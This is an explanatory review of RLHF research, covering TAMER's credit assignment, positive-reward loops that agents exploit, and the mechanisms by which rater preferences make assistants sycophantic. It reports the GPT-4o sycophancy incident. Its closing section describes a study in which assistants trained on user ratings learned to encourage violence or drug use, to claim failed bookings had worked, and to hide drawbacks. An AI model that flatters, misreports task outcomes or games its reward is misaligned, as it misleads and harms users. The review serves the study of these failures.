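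Before reinforcement learning, the models switched to the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, close to the true probabilities. Afterwards, they switched 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. Training had moved them towards the better choice in both cases, even though most of the rewards had come from using the familiar tool. But when the original games showed a switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, the models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 training runs, and training reduced the small probability they had given to switching by between a quarter and a half.

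This is because the method compares a group of attempts at the same problem and learns only from differences in their rewards. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the method makes no update. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning to switch if about 35 of its groups were expected to contain a successful switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. They did not compare intermittent with continuous reward, but their results suggest that how often the better action is tried matters more than how irregularly the old one was rewarded.

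*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, agents in three test environments were more likely to persist with actions suited to their old task when the experimenters gave them a new one. Training that also varied the task reduced this tendency. Neither kind of training varied the reward schedule.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) uses another design from animal psychology. In the original experiments, one dog could stop a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, and a second dog received the same shocks whatever it did. Schulz trained pairs of identical language models on a two-step button game. One copy usually earned a reward for the right sequence, and its twin received the same rewards regardless of its own answers. In all eight pairs, the copy that had earned its rewards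 later learned a new task faster than its twin. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of earned rewards rather than harm from unearned ones. The advantage remained in a second experiment that gave both copies the same answers to train on. The study varied whether rewards depended on the answers, not how regularly rewards came, but it shows that researchers can test designs from animal learning directly on language models.

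### How TAMER credits a late button press

Before language models, researchers trained simpler programs by having people watch them and press one key for reward and another for punishment. One of the main methods, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It is myopic, meaning that it ignores future rewards (γ = 0).

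Trainers take time to react, so the agent may have moved on to another action by the time they press the reward key. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) explains that TAMER assumes a probability distribution for the trainer's delay and divides the credit accordingly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) assumed that a press referred to a moment between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Their agent took a step every 0.8 seconds. If the trainer presses the key 0.3 seconds into a step, 0.15 seconds of the window fall within the current step and 0.1 seconds within the previous one, so the current action gets 60% of the credit and the previous action 40%. Further presses add to these amounts, so a trainer can express stronger approval by pressing faster.

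A later version for more complex tasks, *Deep TAMER* (2017), linked each press to actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, and stored the feedback to reuse in later updates. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER did well when it treated all delays in a window as equally likely, but far worse with a differently shaped distribution. There is no need to guess the delay when a thumbs-down is attached to a particular message, but a thumbs-down for a whole conversation leaves it unclear which messages prompted it.

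In Knox and Stone's live experiments, an action got a score of 0, halfway between reward and punishment, if the trainer pressed nothing. Treating silence as neutral is reasonable when the trainer is watching closely, and Knox and Stone excluded anyone who gave fewer than two ratings per hundred steps. It would be a poor assumption for chatbot users, most of whom never rate anything.

### Why far-sighted agents went in circles

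Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects using human reward had all discounted the future heavily. Programmers who write their own reward rules rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but researchers using human trainers had chosen values such as 0, 0.7 and 0.75. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its value.

They traced this to people's generosity. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

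Generosity causes trouble when a task ends at a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the supply of rewards. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. An agent can step forward and back forever, collecting 1 every two steps. From the moment of a rewarded step, this loop is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

Now suppose the agent could instead finish immediately for a reward of 10.

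| Discount factor γ | Value of the endless loop | Value of finishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | No limit | 10 |

The loop is the better choice when γ exceeds about 0.95. At γ = 1, no finite reward for finishing can outweigh it. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits", and Poole and Lee class the resulting behaviour as reward hacking, meaning the agent earns reward through a flaw in how people specified the reward.

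A low γ has its own drawback. If the only reward is 10 for reaching a goal ten steps away, that reward is worth about 0.01 at the start when γ = 0.5. Short-sighted agents succeed only when the trainer rewards the individual steps, which requires knowing what those steps are.

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone used 19 models of trainers' rewards from an earlier study, in which people had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. They trained new agents on each model with different discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet the agents collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 moved in circuits.

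The trainers in that study worked with short-sighted agents, so their rewards may have suited only those agents. In a second experiment, 42 online participants trained agents that already used the discount factor (γ) being tested. The agent had to cross a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Training ended after five successes or 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose, and agents with γ at 0.9 or 1 completed all five runs significantly less often than agents with γ at 0.

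Some trainers adapted to the agent's γ. Every trainer gave more reward than punishment at γ = 0, but most gave more punishment than reward at 0.99 and above. One participant whose agent had γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 trained reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, which is enough to keep an agent with γ = 1 from ever finishing.

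### Starting again at the goal

In Knox and Stone (2013), *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, the agent returned to the start when it reached the goal. The task no longer ended there, so reaching the goal didn't stop the agent from earning more reward.

Using the same numbers, suppose the goal is ten steps away and pays 10 on the tenth step, with no reward before that. At γ = 0.99, a single trip is worth about 9 and the loop about 50. The change helps because if the agent can repeat the trip indefinitely, the trips together are worth about 96, which is more than the loop. It does not remove every harmful loop. If each trip took 30 steps, repeated trips would be worth only about 29, and circling would still win. But raising all rewards equally no longer affects which option is better. If a trainer adds 0.5 to the reward at every step, both options gain 50 at γ = 0.99, and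 their order stays the same.

For this experiment, Knox and Stone used an algorithm that they named VI-TAMER. It predicts the trainer's rewards as TAMER does, but also calculates what each square is worth in the long run:

value of a square = highest value, over all actions, of (predicted reward + γ × value of the next square)

The agent repeated this calculation for every square about 40 times per step, so it nearly always followed the best plan for the rewards it had learned. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that, with 107 participants, agents performed about equally well at every γ from 0 to 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first success in training a far-sighted agent from live human reward.

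The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route to the goal. Knox and Stone started agents that had mastered the maze from each of ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at values below 0.9. The agents at these other values had learned which steps earned approval but not what the steps were for. The off-path result is less certain than the obstacle result, because agents with different discount factors may have practiced different amounts on those squares.

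Recalculating the value of every square is feasible in a maze of 30 squares but not in most real tasks, so Knox and Stone tested a version that mostly updated squares near the agent's current position. Its agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Generous praise is again the likely cause. Squares start with a value of 0, and praise raises the value of those the agent has visited, so it tends to stay in familiar territory. In another experiment, which added a pit to avoid, VI-TAMER still did best when the task continued after the goal. When the task ended at the goal, the version with local updates did better than VI-TAMER, perhaps because that version was worse at finding loops that accumulate reward.

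Such loops can't occur in standard RLHF because the episode ends with the assistant's reply. They become possible when rewards add up over a conversation that the assistant can prolong.

### Judging the step or the long run

Whether a short-sighted algorithm works depends on what trainers mean by their ratings. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares three possibilities. The trainer may rate only an action's immediate effect, say whether it was the right action, or say whether it improved on the agent's recent behaviour. The third kind of rating reflects the action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the value of what the agent would ordinarily do.

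In one of their examples, an agent chooses between left and right. Going left earns 4 now and 10 at the next step, and going right earns 10 now and nothing later. Left is better whenever γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.9, left is worth 4 + 9 = 13 and right is worth 10. An agent that picks each direction half the time can expect 11.5.

| What the trainer rates | Left | Right | TAMER's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
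| Immediate effect | 4 | 10 | Right |
| Whether the action was correct | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Improvement on recent behaviour | +1.5 | −1.5 | Left |

TAMER fails when the trainer rates actions by their immediate effects, because it relies on ratings that already take the future into account. Q-learning, a standard method, works in this case because it adds the discounted value of the next situation to each reward. It also works when the trainer rates whether each action was correct, at least if correct actions can keep earning 1 forever, as the proof assumes. If the task ends at the goal, the learner can earn more reward by repeatedly stepping back without praise and forward with praise than by finishing, as in the loop above.

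Ratings of improvement are harder for Q-learning because they change as the agent learns. Once the agent always goes left, going left is no longer an improvement, and its rating falls from 1.5 to 0. Shah and colleagues could not prove that Q-learning still works when ratings change in this way, although it did in their simulations.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, E-COACH, keeps a record of all the actions in an episode. Each new rating adjusts the whole record, with later ratings discounted by γ. The original COACH algorithm left out this discount and so behaved as if γ were 1, which would make it go left even when the designer had set γ to 0.3. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of rating, but the proof assumes consistent ratings, and the algorithm may settle on behaviour that is better than close alternatives but not the best possible. They tested the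 algorithms with simulated ratings in a ten-by-ten grid. In these tests, TAMER failed with ratings of immediate effects and had difficulty with ratings of improvement, though other researchers have found that it handles ratings of improvement well.

Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people training an agent seldom rate only the immediate effect of its actions. This helps explain why TAMER worked with live trainers, who could see the maze and knew where the goal was. Someone rating career advice cannot see where it will lead.

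*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports that, in a business simulation, optimising a language model's daily scores for restocking single products raised those scores but lowered profit over 90 days. The scores covered only the immediate effect of each order, but minimum-order fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash meant that each order also affected later days.

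## How does training on ratings make an assistant agree too much?

Suppose a user mentions a false belief while asking a question. The starting model might endorse the belief or correct it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the assistant will agree more often if endorsing replies tend to score higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) made this condition exact and traced it to the people who rate the replies.

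### When agreement rises

In standard RLHF, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is computed over the replies the starting model would give to this prompt, so agreement rises exactly when endorsing replies have larger multipliers, on average, than the other replies.

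If β is large, training changes the model only slightly and the condition becomes simpler. With p as the share of replies that agree at the start,

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing replies − mean score of the others) / β

The direction now depends only on the difference between the two means, or the mean gap.

For example, suppose 40% of replies agree at the start and score 0.5, while all the others score 0. At β = 0.25, each agreeing reply has a multiplier of e², or about 7.4, and each of the others has a multiplier of 1. The new share of agreeing replies is

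(0.4 × 7.4) / (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.83

The same gap has a larger effect when β is smaller. Under mild training, a model that rarely agreed at the start changes less than one that agreed 40% of the time. At β = 0.1 it changes more, because the model that started at 40% has less room to rise.

| KL weight β | Agreement after training, from 40% | Agreement after training, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
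| 1 | 52% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 89% |

When training is strong, the kind of reply with the higher mean score can become less common. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, nine in ten correcting replies score 0, and the tenth scores 2. The mean score is 1 for agreement and 0.2 for correction, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 40% to 53%. At β = 0.25, where training is stronger, agreement falls from 40% to 11%, because the corrections that score 2 now have a multiplier of e⁸, compared with e⁴ for agreement.

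The same reward model can make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then compared the mean scores. Endorsement scored higher on 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, agreement became more common as the highest-scoring reply was chosen from a larger set of new replies. On the other prompts, it became less common. The difference in mean scores might not be the same for replies a model writes without being told which side to take, but it still predicted whether a second model would agree more or less.

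### How raters create the gap

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If the formula fits the raters' choices, the mean gap is the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. If the gap is 0.5 in every pair, raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time.

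The mean gap can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose raters choose between an agreeing reply and a correction. For nine in ten agreeing replies, they choose agreement 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurdly fawning and they choose it only 1% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the mean gap is −0.09 because their strong preference against the fawning replies outweighs their slight preference for the rest.

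Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find it more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as users of a product do.

### A penalty for agreement

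Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. If M₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing replies and M₀ the average among the others, the penalty is

β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the example with a 0.5 gap, M₁ / M₀ is e² and β is 0.25, so the penalty is 0.5. This cancels the advantage of agreement and returns its share to 40%. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one provably departs least from the result of ordinary training.

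The penalty lowers the average score by about 0.22 in this example, since the assistant gives fewer of the replies that the reward model scores highly. It also leaves the original 40% in place. A developer who wants less agreement than the starting model showed needs a larger penalty or a better starting model.

The penalty for agreeing with false beliefs is hard to apply because training needs a way to detect agreement, including agreement by hint or selective framing, and a way to tell whether the user's belief is false. If the system wrongly marks a true belief as false, the penalty discourages a correct reply. The assistant may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps agreement from rising on average,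 though it can still rise on some prompts. They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several replies.

### What the 2023 study found

The idea that raters reward agreement owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. They sometimes abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated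 the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labelled the replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

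The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On a set of 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Fact-checking the responses at the time of rating could have fixed many such errors without waiting for an outcome.

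Optimizing replies for this reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and copied users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, both copying and the tendency to adopt the user's suggested answer decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

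### When does sycophancy appear during training?

Several studies in 2026 tested models whose developers had released copies from successive stages of training. The first copy was the base model, which only predicts text. The next had been trained on example answers, and the one after that on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Most of these models learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

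Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three such models. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer after up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third covers personal advice and averages the rates at which the model validates users, avoids direct guidance and accepts their framing.

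| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
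| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sycophancy in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the model trained on example answers already had at least 92% of its score after preference training. The largest later increase came in a final stage that rewarded checked answers, when OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Rewarding verified results can therefore still leave a model more inclined to side with users on questions that the checker doesn't cover.

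These results do not fully rule out human ratings as a cause of excessive agreement. Other AI models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training, so raters' preferences could have shaped the examples indirectly. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, followed each answer with one of 11 short challenges, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after training on example answers and 32% after preference training.

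Yet human raters had not chosen the preferred replies. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. An AI judge had ranked most of the rest. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way when challenged, but the training pairs contained no examples of this behaviour. OLMo 3 gave way 35% of the time after Blank and colleagues trained it on the Qwen pairs alone, but only 0.6% of the time when they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred.

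The training pairs did not reward agreement in general either, since about 6% of both preferred and rejected replies agreed with a view expressed in the prompt. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues conclude that the training moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the two sources of replies, including traits that no single reply reveals. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made no difference. The covariance condition can still hold in such a case, because the trained model does come to favour agreement, even though this tendency did not come from raters preferring agreement.

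### Two kinds of giving way

The studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, putting a wrong suggestion either in the original question or in a second message after the model had answered.

They also measured how firmly each model held its answer. If a suggestion shifts both models' log-odds by 2 towards a wrong option, a base model whose correct answer led by 1 will switch, but a trained model whose correct answer led by 5 will not. Later training generally increased these leads, so a model could change fewer answers without giving the user's claim any less weight.

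Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Further training mostly kept the order of which suggestions had more influence. In ten comparisons between types of suggestion, repeated across models and datasets, the direction was the same for the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases.

The tendency to give way in conversation appeared later. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. They gave way more often when the user named a wrong answer, adopting it 61–100% of the time when it came in reply to their own answer, compared with 12–52% when it was in the original question.

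This behaviour was already present after training on example answers. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also found that base models generally gave way to hints and other misleading cues much less than their trained descendants did. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested gave way more often, but they faced rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason.

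These stage-by-stage results suggest that the choice of example answers, and of the models that write them, can matter as much as the ratings. The results all come from fairly small open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest commercial assistants may differ. None of the studies tested the effect of judging replies at different times.

### Preference data, AI judges and user profiles

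*From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examined the human ratings and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In Anthropic's preference data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

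Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. The datasets differed more when users were wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are, what they see and what instructions they are given.

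An AI judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. The study used 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For each value, a language model wrote one set of grading rules that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Some of the rules equated supportiveness with validating the user's views. After 1,000 steps of training, versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with rules that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained with the opposite rules. Emphasising values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

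Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, without any training. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Training may have made the models sensitive to profiles, but a change in reward schedule cannot explain why the same model behaves differently on two prompts.

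### Biased raters and early ratings

Raters may reward agreement because they like being agreed with, or because they wrongly expect the agreeable answer to turn out well. Waiting for the outcome before rating helps only with the second problem, since a rater who likes agreement itself will reward it at any time. We can't tell which problem is present from ratings given right after reading the answer.

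In the earlier example, agreement scores 0.5 more than correction, and training raises the rate of agreement from 40% to 83%. Two raters could both give that 0.5 gap when they first read the replies, but for different reasons. One expects both replies to work out equally well and adds 0.5 because agreement is pleasant. The other doesn't find agreement pleasant but expects it to work out better by 0.5. Suppose correction later proves better for the user by 0.2. Once they know this, the first rater still favours agreement by 0.3, while the second favours correction by 0.2.

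| Why the rater favoured agreement | Gap on reading | Agreement after training | Gap after the outcome | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked agreement | 0.5 | 83% | 0.3 | 69% |
| Misjudged the outcome | 0.5 | 83% | −0.2 | 23% |

A longer horizon would not correct the first rater either. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its 2025 GPT-4o update to training that had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That explanation is compatible with both causes.

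Experiments with users confirm that approval and usefulness can differ, but they don't separate these causes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of an assistant, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. On a separate test, the version told to put accuracy first kept 81.9% accuracy under pressure, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so a reward based on email quality would have neither penalized nor favored the accuracy-first version.

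Users do not always want more agreement. The two versions that Naveed and Fain instructed to be sycophantic did not earn significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one. The ordinary versions may already have been about as agreeable as users wanted.

To show that timing matters, an experiment would have to change the time of judgement and keep everything else the same. Researchers could randomly assign comparable raters to judge the same pairs of replies under four conditions:

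- on reading the replies
- on reading them, with a reliable fact-check or forecast
- after a delay, without learning the outcome
- after a delay, with the outcome known

If delay alone reduced raters' preference for bad agreement, they might just need time to lose their first enthusiasm. If only knowing the outcome reduced it, that would support hindsight feedback. If an immediate forecast of the outcome worked just as well, the early raters lacked information that developers could supply without waiting. The researchers would need outcomes for every case, including those where users would rather not report back.

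They would also need to train an assistant on each set of ratings, using the same method and number of judgements, and compare the assistants on new cases with known outcomes. A smaller gap among raters would not be enough, because learning the outcome cut the first rater's gap from 0.5 to 0.3 and training still raised agreement from 40% to 69%.

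## What happens when users' instant reactions become the reward?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

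### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

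Changes that look harmless separately can together make an assistant agree with users more often than it corrects them. As an invented example, suppose the combined reward is 0.1 higher for correcting the user than for agreeing, the KL weight β is 0.1, and the starting model is equally likely to do either. After training, the assistant agrees 27% of the time. Now suppose two changes each shift the reward by 0.08 towards agreement. Either change alone raises the agreement rate to 45%, so the assistant still corrects more often than not. Both together raise it to 65%.

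OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer, more cautious explanation later that week said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The first explanation also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so OpenAI may have changed how it used them in the update rather than introduced them. Neither explanation compares two models that differ only in the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

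The checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Users of the new version seemed to like it. But such tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they share the weakness of the reward that OpenAI had just added. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better both in training and in the test.

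Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped reveal a problem that it had probably helped cause. OpenAI does not say which kinds of feedback were unfavourable,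 but users can describe a pattern in a written complaint, which they can't do with a thumbs rating.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure this or how long it would wait before doing so. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant reaction only if people find out how the advice worked out.

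### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's clearest later statement on the subject is the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had longer to think. One example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise the possibility of regret, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

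This standard relies on the model's predictions, which can be wrong. The new Spec also covers the use of memories, which had sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want.

None of these passages explains how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training. A developer can publish a rule against seeking approval and still train on a reward that encourages it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

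### Training a model on nothing but thumbs

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when user ratings are the only reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the replies.

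In each round of training, the assistant held new conversations, and the researchers picked out those with especially good or bad ratings. They then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it needs only a label for each reply, not a comparison of two replies. The updated assistant held the next set of conversations, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

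Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected user ratings to encourage bad behaviour. Altogether, these contained about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | Assistant turns | What users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use, sometimes with practical tips |
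| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking a trip | 2 | Apparent success, since they could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had worked, discourage the trip or change the subject |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | 2 | Whatever the assistant said after they had taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |

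The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Llama had behaved almost entirely well at the start, except in some of its advice on risky steps and in often agreeing with users on politics. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In the two one-turn settings, each episode ended with the rating of a single reply, so the assistant had no later reward to neglect and a longer horizon would have changed nothing. It learned to encourage drug use because these users liked being encouraged. This is an extreme form of the reward-gap mechanism described in the previous section.

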